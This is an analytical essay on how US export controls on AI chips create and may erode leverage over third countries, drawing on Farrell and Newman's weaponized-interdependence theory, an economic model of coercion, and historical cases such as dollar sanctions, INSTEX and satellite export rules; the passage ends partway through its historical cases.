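# Weaponized interdependence and third-country reactions to US chip controls

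## How control of a supply network becomes leverage, and how leverage is lost

Weaponized interdependence is the use of control over the central points of a global economic network to coerce other countries or gather information about them. The term comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, which took its main examples from bank messaging and the internet. The most ambitious example since then is the American effort to decide who may buy AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022, the United States has required government licences to export the most advanced of these chips and the machines that make them. China is the main target, but the controls also affect many other countries, because a chip sold in Malaysia or the Gulf can be sent on to China, and because some of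 the machines come from Dutch and Japanese firms.

The theory holds that a state controlling a central point in a supply network gains leverage, which here means the harm it can do by cutting off supply. It also holds that heavy use of this leverage drives other countries to build alternatives, which weakens the leverage. China's behaviour is a weak test of the second claim, because a country directly targeted by the controls will look for substitutes anyway. Third countries, meaning all those other than the United States and China, are a better test because most of them can still buy American chips and have to decide how much to keep relying on them.

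### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman hold that important networks tend to become more lopsided as they grow. Earlier liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were more hopeful. They accepted that the United States looked like the centre of many global networks, but they expected other centres to emerge and the imbalance to shrink. They also thought dependence mostly runs both ways, so that coercion also harms whoever tries it.

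The argument starts with nodes, which are the members of a network (banks, companies, computers), and ties, which are the connections between them. In simple models of growth, a newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. If the odds are strictly proportional, a node with 20 ties is ten times as likely as a node with two to gain the next tie, so early leads compound. Ties also concentrate because some services gain value with every additional user, unit costs fall with scale, and firms at the centre learn faster from the extra information that passes through them. Most members end up depending on a few hubs.

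Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a private system that a New York rival was building. Nobody involved meant to create a tool of state power. SWIFT began service in 1977 with about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

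To displace a hub like this, a challenger needs a better service and must also persuade many users to move together. Farrell and Newman treat this lock-in as strong in the short to medium term, but they do not think every market has it. Oil, for instance, comes from enough sellers that no single state can close the market. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that dependence on a hub differs from ordinary dependence between two countries, because a buyer can leave a single seller more easily than it can leave a system that everyone else uses.

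### Watching, cutting off, and the means to do either

A state with power over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch every inmate. It can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a point in the network that buyers cannot easily bypass and that one or a few states can close.

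A state with a hub on its territory also needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. Farrell and Newman chose their cases to show the difference this makes. Much of the world's internet traffic ran through American companies and cables, and after September 2001 the National Security Agency collected it on a vast scale. Its former director Michael Hayden called this "a home game for us". Yet Washington had no legal means to order those companies to cut other countries off. In bank messaging, the United States and its European allies could both monitor traffic and cut countries off, as long as they agreed. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could make little use of SWIFT on its own.

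Institutions can also change quickly. In the conversation *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman 2026), Farrell recalled that before 2001 the US Treasury, which saw itself as a protector of the financial system, had helped SWIFT turn away FBI requests for data. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury reversed its position, and the government became more willing and able to exploit a network that had hardly changed.

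Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to act together. This matters a good deal for AI chips.

### The claim about overuse

At the end of their 2019 article, Farrell and Newman briefly argue that states stay in a network only while the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Each act of coercion raises the expected harm, both for its target and for any state that fears being next. These states may withdraw from the network, try to turn it against the stronger power, or rebuild it to reduce their exposure. Firms may also leave if state control costs them more than the hub saves them.

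How quickly a state loses this leverage depends on who leaves the network. Farrell and Newman expect piecemeal efforts by rivals such as China and Russia to weaken global networks slowly. Drawing on earlier work by Drezner, they argue that rapid change is more likely if American allies defect. Western European states already control some important nodes or could credibly set up rivals to them, while most adversaries are much further from being able to do so. In 2019, Farrell and Newman judged that Europe still gained more than it lost from American dominance, and that its first experiments with independent payment channels would have little practical effect in the short term.

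"Weaponized Interdependence" states that its arguments give no precise predictions about what other states will do. It also doesn't specify how much coercion would drive states out of a network, or how long the resulting loss of leverage should take. This makes the claim that coercion erodes leverage hard to refute, because if no state has left yet, a defender can always answer that the coercion has not been severe enough. The article's evidence is suggestive at best. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, the decision "appears to have precipitated" a rethink in Beijing about foreign chips. Before the First World War, Germany responded to British control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. Both cases involve rivals, and neither shows that the stronger state lost power.

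Later writers have repeated the claim with more confidence. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, describes a feedback loop in which each use of a chokepoint slightly reduces US power and the losses add up. He thinks the loop now extends to areas that Washington has never exploited, such as cloud computing, because governments assume it could eventually use anything against anyone. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) applied the same reasoning to chip rules. Published weeks after the rule it discusses, it too was forecasting when it warned of a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift" away from American control among countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries.

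Farrell and Newman have since shifted their emphasis to what happens when many powers collect chokepoints at once. They wrote *The Chokepoint Trap* with the political scientist Yeling Tan, and Farrell (2026) summarises it in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*. The essay argues that each power collects chokepoints to feel safer, the others feel threatened and respond in kind, and all end up less secure. If that is right, a country might build its own chip industry out of fear of Washington, of Beijing, or of the wider competition for chokepoints, and we could not tell which from the factories alone.

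### Who controls what in AI chips

An AI chip passes through several layers of supply before anyone can use it. In the table below, the market shares for chip design and cloud services come from Fishman. An archived MacroPolo supply-chain map covers design software, fabrication and lithography, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the parts of a finished chip.

| Supply layer | What it provides | Firms at the centre | Home country |
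|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The plan of the processor | Nvidia (over 85% of the AI chip market), AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Design software | Programs for laying out circuits | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| Fabrication | Manufacture of the processor | TSMC (about 90% of the most advanced chips), Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
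| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (sole supplier) | Netherlands |
| Cloud service | Computing power for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (over 70% together) | United States |

TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts this packaging as one of three bottlenecks in production, along with memory and processor wafers.

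The United States has direct authority over chip design, design software and most of the cloud. Other governments have jurisdiction over fabrication, most memory and the best lithography. Washington influences these through diplomatic pressure, as with ASML, and through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. American power over chips therefore depends partly on the consent of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, the kind of allies whose defection Farrell and Newman thought most dangerous.

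Chips also differ from SWIFT in that leaving takes less coordination but far more engineering. A country that builds a competitive processor can use it whatever its neighbours do, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT on its own loses touch with other banks, however good its new system. Drezner suggests that technologies needing huge fixed investment are harder for newcomers to disrupt, and lithography fits this well. Even ASML, the only company that knows how to make its machines, needs 18 months to build one, according to MacroPolo, which puts the price above $150 million.

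Fishman proposes three tests of a real chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must have a near monopoly, typically around 90% of the market. Buyers must lack short-term substitutes. And cutting off supply must hurt the target much more than it hurts the state imposing the cutoff. Advanced AI chips meet these tests much better than medical masks, which failed the second. China supplied about three-quarters of American mask imports in early 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year.

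The market for high-bandwidth memory shows how little suppliers can lose from a cut-off. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of this memory, worth roughly $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then closed that market. By the second half of 2025, American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply, and the three makers have effectively sold out. Suppliers lose little by complying with the controls while this shortage lasts, but they will have more reason to resist if it eases.

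### The controls so far, and the machinery behind them

The first broad controls, in October 2022, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. In 2023 the Biden administration extended licensing requirements to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that chips would leak to China (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Controls added in December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory. According to a discussion at Lawfare, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied to the whole world and added the weights (the learned numerical contents) of some of the most powerful AI models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. In June 2026 it directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) contrasts this order with the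 administration's stated aim of exporting American AI.

Washington's institutional capacity to run controls on this scale is less certain than its hold over the hubs. In *America's plan to control global AI*, a January 2025 essay on the Diffusion Rule, Farrell described the rule as five bets. The two technical bets were that more computing power would keep producing better AI, and that human-level AI was close enough for a short lead to become a lasting one. The others were that export controls could keep chips from China, that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could administer the scheme, and that the incoming administration would want it.

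The last bet failed within four months. Farrell's doubts about the technical bets look weaker now because AI has advanced so fast since, and by October 2026 he himself was describing China as struggling to catch up without ASML's best machines. His doubts about administration hold up better. Officials enforcing financial sanctions can follow money through a few central clearing systems. No such record exists for goods, product codes are vague, and chip companies fight the rules harder than banks do. The Bureau had too few people and poor information systems. Carnegie adds that smuggling tends to shift to new countries whenever Washington closes off old ones. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, also questions whether the chip controls are as effective as their advocates believe.

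A country that can get restricted chips through a middleman has less reason to build its own. Poor enforcement therefore lowers American leverage today, but it also weakens the motive to escape that leverage.

### Three questions for every case

Governments from Brussels to New Delhi are announcing chip factories, home-designed processors and national data centres, often under the label "sovereign AI", meaning AI that no foreign state can switch off. Whether these announcements prove that coercion backfires depends on three questions.

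1. Did US coercion cause the policy, or did industrial or security aims?
2. At which supply layer did the country build an alternative?
3. Did US leverage measurably fall?

Timing helps show whether the chip controls caused a policy. A subsidy planned before October 2022 cannot be a reaction to the controls, though later ones may have enlarged it. Governments also want factories for the jobs and a second source of chips because supply is short. Ministers have an incentive to present all of this as a defence of sovereignty, so their speeches are weaker evidence than a change in budget or supplier soon after a particular US action.

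A country can become independent at one stage of the chip supply chain and still depend on foreign suppliers at the others. A government that fills a national data centre with Nvidia processors controls the building and its data, but still needs Washington's permission for the next shipment. Designing its own processor reduces this dependence, but if TSMC makes it, with American design software and Korean memory, the United States still has several ways to stop production. Buying Huawei's chips would reduce US leverage further, but would give China leverage instead. Some governments may prefer to hedge by keeping ties with both suppliers, so that neither can cut them off completely.

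Leverage is the hardest of the three to measure. It depends on what a country could still obtain elsewhere if it refused an American demand and lost access. The next best supplier's price, quality and delivery time are therefore better evidence than the amount a government has promised to spend. Market share can overstate or understate leverage. Nvidia's sales may hold up while buyers quietly prepare a replacement, and a small alternative can matter if it could grow quickly in a crisis, which is how Fishman sees China's own payments system. The concessions Washington still obtains are also useful evidence, provided the other government did not already want to make them.

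## An economic model of coercion and diversification

Farrell and Newman did not specify how much coercion would drive a state out of a network. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) offers a way to calculate this. In its model, governments decide how much to depend on a dominant state, knowing that it may later exploit them. The paper's main example is finance, and it makes no estimate for AI chips, but the logic applies to any input that gets cheaper or better as more people use it. The model also gives a rough idea of how much leverage a supplier loses when its customers find a second source.

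### Dependence first, demands later

The model has one dominant state, which the paper calls the hegemon, and many other countries. Every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions that steer what its own firms buy, and cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which they must meet a demand or lose access to everything the hegemon controls. The demand may be for money, a change in what the firm buys, or a political concession. Production and trade take place last.

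A firm that refuses the dominant state's demands avoids the cost of complying but loses that state's inputs. Its outside option is what it can earn without them. Suppose a company earns 100 with American chips and 60 without them. Washington can then demand anything that costs the company up to 40. If a second supplier appears and the company could earn 80 without American chips, that limit falls to 20, even if the company keeps buying American chips.

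Since the dominant state asks for as much as it can get, the firm ends up no better off than if it had refused. The dominant state therefore wants a wide gap between how well the firm does with the state's inputs and how well it does without them, while the other government cares only about raising the firm's outside option. Clayton and colleagues call the measures that government takes to do so anti-coercion policy.

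### Why the gains from trade bring dependence with them

In the paper's main example, banks everywhere can use a global financial service run from the United States, a home service, or a mix of the two. Each extra user anywhere makes the global service more useful to all the others, whereas a home service improves only with domestic use. These economies of scale mean that the world as a whole gains when banks use the global service heavily, but they also make countries dependent on it. As banks move to the global service, the home services lose users and get worse, so a country loses more by refusing an American demand.

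Chips also have economies of scale and network effects. Designing a processor costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, and programmers prefer to write software for the chips that most customers own.

A dominant state has reason to push such dependence further than is good for everyone else. It encourages use of its own service, as a planner acting for the whole world would, but it also discourages foreign alternatives, because weak alternatives strengthen its threat. Clayton and colleagues suggest that China may similarly gain power by subsidising its manufactured exports, since cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own factories.

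By this reasoning, a state that wants leverage should sell widely, and an export ban gives up leverage over the buyers it shuts out. The general version of the model also allows for a dominant state with other aims, such as holding back military research that threatens it. American policy towards China looks more like this than like an attempt to extract concessions. Policy towards third countries is harder to classify, because Washington wants both to sell to them and to get their help in keeping chips from China.

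In the model, the best anti-coercion policy is to do nothing if a home industry gets no better or cheaper as it grows and prices do not change. A national chip programme that never reaches a useful scale would come close to meeting these conditions.

### The measure of power

Clayton and colleagues define power as the proportional loss of profit that a country's producers would suffer if the dominant state cut them off. They calculate it from trade data with the following formula, given here with simpler letters:

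Power = β/(1−β) × the sum, over sectors, of w × 1/(1−η) × ln[1 − f + f × (1−s)^((η−1)/(σ−1))]

- w is the share of the country's spending on inputs that goes to the sector.
- f is the share of that sector's spending that goes on imports.
- s is the share of those imports that the dominant state controls.
- σ measures how easily foreign suppliers substitute for one another.
- η measures how easily home products substitute for imports.
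- β describes how output responds to scale. The paper sets it at 0.8, which makes the first term 4.

A dominant state has more power over a country when that country spends heavily on an input, imports most of it, buys most of those imports from the dominant state and has only poor substitutes. Applying this measure to 2019 data, the paper finds that finance is an important source of American power, while Chinese power comes almost entirely from goods. The United States and its allies together often control over 80 or 90% of a country's imported financial services.

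### A worked example with imported chips

Suppose a country imports all its AI chips, so that f is 1. Home products then drop out of the formula, and the part of power that comes from chips is proportional to

ln(1/(1−s)) / (σ−1)

This is an illustration, since the formula was not designed for a single product like this one. If spending and σ stay fixed, power depends only on the logarithm.

| Supplier's share of chip imports (s) | ln(1/(1−s)) | Power compared with a 95% share |
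|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 100% |
| 85% | 1.90 | 63% |
| 70% | 1.20 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 23% |

When the main supplier's share falls from 95 to 85%, it loses over a third of its power over the country. A fall from 50 to 40% would remove only about 6% of the power it had at 95%. The first drop has a larger effect because it triples the other suppliers' share, from 5 to 15%, and the country would turn to them in a cut-off. This gives some support to Fishman's rule of thumb that a real chokepoint needs about 90% of the market.

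A good argument for hedging is that a small rival taking market share from a dominant supplier gains much less power than the dominant supplier loses. If all ten points went to a rival that previously had 5%, the rival's logarithm would rise from 0.05 to 0.16, a gain about a tenth the size of the dominant supplier's loss. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that, in finance, a small or medium-sized economy can resist much American pressure if an alternative provider has 10% of the market, without becoming vulnerable to that provider.

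Home production reduces power less than shifting purchases to other foreign suppliers does. Under the paper's values for goods in general (σ = 6 and η = 3), buying a tenth of chips at home cuts power by about 17% if the dominant supplier keeps 95% of the remaining imports. Shifting ten percentage points to other foreign suppliers cuts it by 37%. The gap arises entirely because the paper treats home products as poorer substitutes for imports than imports from different countries are for one another. That assumption may be wrong for some chips, but it seems fair for a first national processor competing with Nvidia.

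### How large the American share is

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the computing power that five chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same total peak speed.

| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
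| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The four American companies supplied about 97% of this total. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) put Nvidia alone at about three-fifths of AI computing power. Nvidia's strongest challenger, Google, is also American. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that shipments of Google's AI chips through the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Google's growth gives buyers an alternative if Nvidia raises its prices, but not if the US government refuses a licence.

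The 97% is probably a little too high, because the count omits Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon, three more Chinese suppliers listed in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Small corrections matter a lot near 100%. The logarithm is 3.51 at 97% and would be 2.66 at 93%, about a quarter less.

A world share is also only a stand-in for the American share of each country's own imports, which the formula requires. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The remaining quarter or so includes every other American company and all third countries. A third country that buys no Chinese chips may have an American share close to 100%, where the formula is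 no longer useful because the predicted loss approaches infinity.

### One state's share or a coalition's

Clayton and colleagues calculate a dominant state's power in two ways. The narrow version counts only that state's own supply, while the coalition version adds its allies' supply, assuming they would join a cut-off. In finance, the United States alone can threaten that American banks will refuse a customer, and with its coalition it can threaten that SWIFT will too. The paper's American coalition includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so it covers every country that dominates a layer of the chip supply chain.

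If a country designs its own processor and pays TSMC to make it, the narrow American share of its chip supply falls but the coalition share doesn't. The project protects the country against an American refusal to sell finished processors, but not against a refusal that Taiwan supports.

A coalition's power also depends on its members' consent. If a coalition controls 95% of an input and a member supplying ten percentage points of it refuses to take part, the coalition's share falls to 85% and its power falls by over a third, just as it would if a new competitor had taken that share. This is consistent with Farrell and Newman's worry about allied defection.

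The formula treats allies as rival sellers of similar products, but TSMC, ASML and Nvidia mostly work in different layers of the chip supply chain, and a buyer needs all of them. If Taiwan refused to join a cut-off, Washington could still block Nvidia's sales. A separate share for each layer is therefore more informative than one figure for AI as a whole, and a country's exposure depends largely on the layer with the fewest alternatives.

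### Why defence is costly, and why restraint can pay

In the finance example, the dominant state would eventually take all the gains from using its service. Each government foresees this and bans the service, whatever the others do, so the world splits into separate national systems. Every country ends up worse off than if no state could coerce others and governments still pursued their own interests. Even the dominant state loses, because it has nobody left to threaten. Each government has good reason to protect its own country, but it ignores the harm to the others, for whom the service is less useful with fewer users.

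Complete separation is an extreme result, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge. In their general model, countries use less of the dominant state's inputs but don't abandon them. They may do better or worse than they would without a dominant state, because that state also helps coordinate the use of an efficient common system.

A dominant state can avoid some of this damage by limiting itself in advance, for example by committing to take only a fixed fraction of what foreign firms earn with access. It collects nothing if the fraction is zero and drives everyone away if the fraction is very large. In the finance example, a sufficiently small fraction leaves both the dominant state and the other countries better off than no commitment. The paper suggests that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can serve as this kind of commitment. In *Comment*, a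 response to a companion paper, the political economist Frieden (2026) interprets the postwar institutions similarly. He adds that the Trump administration seems to think the arrangement does not serve American interests well enough.

A promise like this only works if buyers believe it. The short life of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that it would be hard to make a credible one for chips.

In the model, governments diversify because they expect coercion, so a state can lose leverage before it has coerced anyone, rather than only through overuse as in the usual account. This makes the causes of diversification harder to trace, because a third country's chip programme may be a reaction to what Washington did to China, even if Washington has always treated the third country well. Real governments probably learn more slowly than those in the model. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu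 and colleagues, 2026) simulates a target that starts resisting only after it notices the pressure.

### Where the model fits chips badly

Clayton and colleagues model the medium run, in which firms that lose access can completely rearrange their purchases but their country has no time to build a new industry. The model probably understates the immediate disruption for a company that has to rewrite software and join another supplier's queue. But chips already in a data centre keep working after a cut-off, so some of the harm comes only when the owner needs to add or replace chips. Over ten years, a country could build alternatives that the formula leaves out.

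The formula also holds prices constant. That is reasonable for one small country, whose orders hardly affect the market, but much less so if several countries lose access at once. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a rush to the remaining sellers would raise prices or lengthen waits.

The formula also does not cap how much a rival can sell. I would expect this to matter most for chips if the cut-off buyers were large.

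A supplier with 5% of a country's imports is a viable alternative only if it can expand. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and they attribute much of its difficulty in expanding to export controls. American controls on China may therefore give third countries a reason to look for alternatives while keeping the main alternative scarce.

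The largest gap is that the paper does not estimate σ for AI chips. It uses 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services. If a supplier with 95% of imports withdrew, the effective price of the imported input would rise to about 1.8 times its original level with a σ of 6, and to about 47 times with a σ of 1.78. Measured power is more than six times as high with the lower value. The percentages in the worked example are the same for both values, but only if σ stays fixed, and Frieden points out that pressure itself can produce new substitutes. If chip controls led programmers to make their software run on any processor, American power would fall even before market shares changed.

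Finally, the model has only one state that can coerce, so it leaves out the leverage that Beijing would gain over Huawei's customers.

### What trade data and past sanctions add

*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) measures power by comparing the harm to each side when two countries stop trading. It simulates this for all 3,160 pairs among 80 economies, using a table of trade between 50 industries in each. In the simulation, buyers turn to their existing suppliers for replacements, but 30% of the lost trade is not replaced, and shortages spread to other producers. In the median pair, the weaker side loses 4.4 times as large a share of its economic activity as the stronger side. The United States is the stronger side against all 79 partners, and China against 78.

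The study also checks these estimates against history. In 36 decisions to start trade sanctions between 1998 and 2022, the initiator was the stronger side 32 times. In a larger sanctions database, the initiator was stronger in 170 of 185 episodes, and in 123 of 138 without the American ones. These results support the idea that states coerce when they have much less to lose than their targets. The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because the United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions and are stronger than almost every other country. The test also doesn't measure whether the targets gave in or later became less dependent.

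These simulations cover whole trading relationships in the short run, so they cannot show how much power comes from chips. They do suggest that chip diversification offers limited protection. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94% of pairs, mainly because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. A country that found another source for every American chip would remove one threat, but the United States could still threaten the rest of their trade.

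## Four earlier cases: dollar payments, satellites, rare earths and Cold War export controls

The economic model explains why buyers diversify, but not how long this takes. Four earlier cases give a rough indication. In each, one or more states restricted access to a payment system or a supply of goods, and those affected looked for ways around the restrictions.

| Case | Measure | Alternative | Time it took | Leverage left |
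|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar payments | US financial sanctions, much more common since about 2008 | Europe's INSTEX, Russian and Chinese payment systems, gold | INSTEX needed 14 months for its only sale; China's system has run since 2015 | Most of it |
| Commercial satellites | US munitions rules from 1999 | European satellites without controlled American parts | About six years | Weaker for some years, then partly restored |
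| Rare earths | Chinese export limits in 2010 | New mines, and users who needed less | About two years for prices, longer for mines | Most of it, in refining |
| CoCom | Western ban on sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994 | Theft, smuggling and purchases from laxer allies | Decades | A Western lead, though probably a shorter one |

### Dollar payments

Most dollar payments between countries pass through American banks. About 95% of them are handled by 40 to 50 banks in a clearing system called CHIPS, the political scientist Daniel McDowell says in the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Dan McDowell on Bucking the Buck*. These banks must refuse anyone on the US Treasury's blacklist. Secondary sanctions can put foreign banks and companies on the blacklist too for dealing with a target, even if their business has no connection to the United States. The Treasury had financial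 sanctions programmes against four countries in 2000 and 21 in 2020.

In March 2016 the Treasury Secretary, Jacob Lew, warned against overusing this power. *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions* argues that if sanctions make business too complicated or unpredictable, transactions may move outside the United States, making later sanctions less effective. Lew worried most about secondary sanctions, which even close allies saw as an attempt to impose American foreign policy on everyone else. He did not expect the dollar's role to collapse quickly, because he thought existing alternatives could not fully replace it. He thought the danger would grow only if those alternatives took on a larger role.

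A good test came in May 2018, when the Trump administration left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, including secondary ones. European governments wanted to keep the agreement, but their companies had to choose between doing business in Iran and keeping access to the American financial system, and they pulled out of Iran. This was the kind of dispute with allies that Farrell and Newman thought most dangerous to American control.

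Britain, France and Germany founded INSTEX in January 2019 to keep some trade with Iran going without cross-border payments. Suppose a German firm owes an Iranian exporter €1 million for pistachios, and an Iranian hospital owes a French firm €1 million for medicine. The German firm can pay the French firm and the hospital can pay the exporter, so no money has to enter or leave Iran. INSTEX was to match such debts in Europe, and an Iranian counterpart would do the same in Iran.

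INSTEX completed one sale, of blood treatment medication worth about €500,000, in March 2020. By the time it closed in 2023, ten European governments were shareholders. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), they accused Iran of blocking further transactions for political reasons. In Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, an early proponent of the scheme puts most of the blame on Europe. Junior diplomats ran the company at first, and finance ministries and central banks often refused to help. Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019. After that, European firms owed Iran too little to offset what Iranian buyers owed Europe, and the governments never provided the euros to cover the difference.

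INSTEX is therefore weak evidence about what a determined Europe could do, but it does show that angry speeches about economic sovereignty don't reliably predict what governments will do next. Even with more money, the scheme could not have protected manufacturers that feared losing their American customers, because it was only a payment channel.

Russia moved much faster. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned Russian officials, oligarchs and major companies. During that year, according to McDowell, the dollar's share of Russia's reserves fell from about 45% to 20%, and the share of its exports to China priced in dollars fell from about 80% to 30%. Russia switched much of this to euros. When it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Europe joined the American sanctions, and Russia lost access to most of its more than $600 billion in reserves, including its euros, but kept its yuan and gold. In the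 economic model's terms, Russia had reduced the American share of its finances but not the coalition's share.

Russia had also been building its own bank messaging system, SPFS, since 2014. It has mostly served Russian banks, and foreign banks can still refuse payments that might put them on the blacklist.

McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* (2023) looks for similar behaviour across many countries. Its chapter on gold, *The Anti-Dollar Gold Rush*, finds that gold reserves grew faster in countries under US sanctions and in those at high risk of them. The economic model predicts this result for countries that are only at risk. Gold is harder to spend than Treasury bonds, but no foreign government can freeze what a country keeps in its own vaults. Niazi's (2024) review, which has the same title as the book, notes that the book also links sanctions to lower holdings of Treasury bonds and less use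 of the dollar in trade.

These are associations, and a quarrel with Washington could produce both the sanctions and the gold purchases. Turkey, for example, bought around 300 tonnes of gold between 2017 and 2020, when it was also arranging to buy Russian weapons. McDowell also distinguishes trying to leave the dollar from succeeding. Venezuela tried with an oil-backed cryptocurrency, which failed. He concludes that overusing sanctions may make them less effective against American adversaries in the future, while the dollar remains the world's main currency.

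China has built the largest alternative. Its clearing system for yuan payments, CIPS, grew from 19 direct and 176 indirect participants at its launch in 2015 to 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants by the end of 2025, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Sanctions are only one possible reason for this growth. FXC Intelligence (2026) cites a Standard Chartered economist who links rising volumes to the yuan's stability and China's investment in the system. The membership figures also overstate use abroad, because Hong Kong accounted for about 73% of China's cross-border yuan payments in March 2023. Even so, a bank that has joined can still use CIPS to trade with China if it loses access to dollars. Evans, in *The hollow dollar?*, finds that the dollar is still the main reserve currency but faces growing competition in payments.

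The usual measure of the dollar's standing is its share of central banks' foreign currency reserves. This share was roughly 65% when Lew spoke. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 56.70%, according to IMF data in EconoTimes' *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). Central Banking's *Dollar's share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2* (2026) attributes the latest dip to a rise in euro holdings.

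Changes in the dollar's share of reserves over a quarter or two mean very little, because a weaker dollar lowers the share even if nobody sells any dollars. The reported share fell from 57.79% to 56.32% in the second quarter of 2025, but the IMF's *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) attributes most of the fall to exchange rates. Reserve figures also leave out a growing part of what governments own. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that state banks and pension funds have absorbed most of the recent growth, and that their dollar share is at least as high as that of reserves. Chinese state banks hold about 70% of their offshore foreign currency assets in dollars, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which Beijing disclosed a figure.

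Plans for dollar reserves may be changing before the holdings do. In *For the First Time, Central Banks Plan to Hold Fewer Dollars*, Mann (2026) reports a survey of ninety central banks and wealth funds in which more planned to reduce their dollars over the next decade than to increase them. Yet reserves are only an indirect measure of leverage. Sanctions work because companies and banks need to make dollar payments, and they may still need to after their central bank has bought gold.

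Washington still thinks the threat is worth making. In August 2026 it announced secondary sanctions aimed at Iran's main trading partners, according to Nation Magazine's *Tracking the Crisis* (2026). The magazine, which is hostile to the policy, says China is defying the sanctions. If large Chinese banks kept dealing with Iran and suffered no harm, that would be much stronger evidence of lost US leverage than a small change in reserves.

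### Commercial satellites

In 1998 Congress decided to put commercial communications satellites on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, from March 1999. It acted after American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. A foreign satellite containing controlled American parts now needed a State Department licence and in practice could no longer launch on a Chinese rocket.

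The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with satellites designed to contain no controlled American parts. Several customers launched these satellites on Chinese rockets from the mid-2000s. Alcatel could do this in a few years because it already knew how to build satellites and had to replace only certain components.

American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which takes these figures from a US Air Force assessment, attributes the fall to the controls. If a typical buyer's purchases had shifted by the same amount, the economic model's formula would put the loss of American power at about 47%.

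The cause of the fall is less certain than its size. Demand for satellites slumped after the telecoms crash of 2000 and 2001, and European manufacturers were becoming stronger competitors anyway. The industry also sells so few large satellites a year that a handful of orders can noticeably shift market shares. The controls gave some buyers a clear reason to avoid American parts, but two market shares seven years apart cannot show how many buyers did so for that reason.

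The United States later regained some of the lost leverage. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space stopped marketing the satellites as free of controlled parts, after an American supplier turned out to have misclassified some components. Congress had just allowed the president to relax the rules, and in 2014 most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. The ban on exports to China, the restriction Congress had originally cared about, stayed in place. Loosening the rules for everyone else removed much of the reason to design satellites without American parts.

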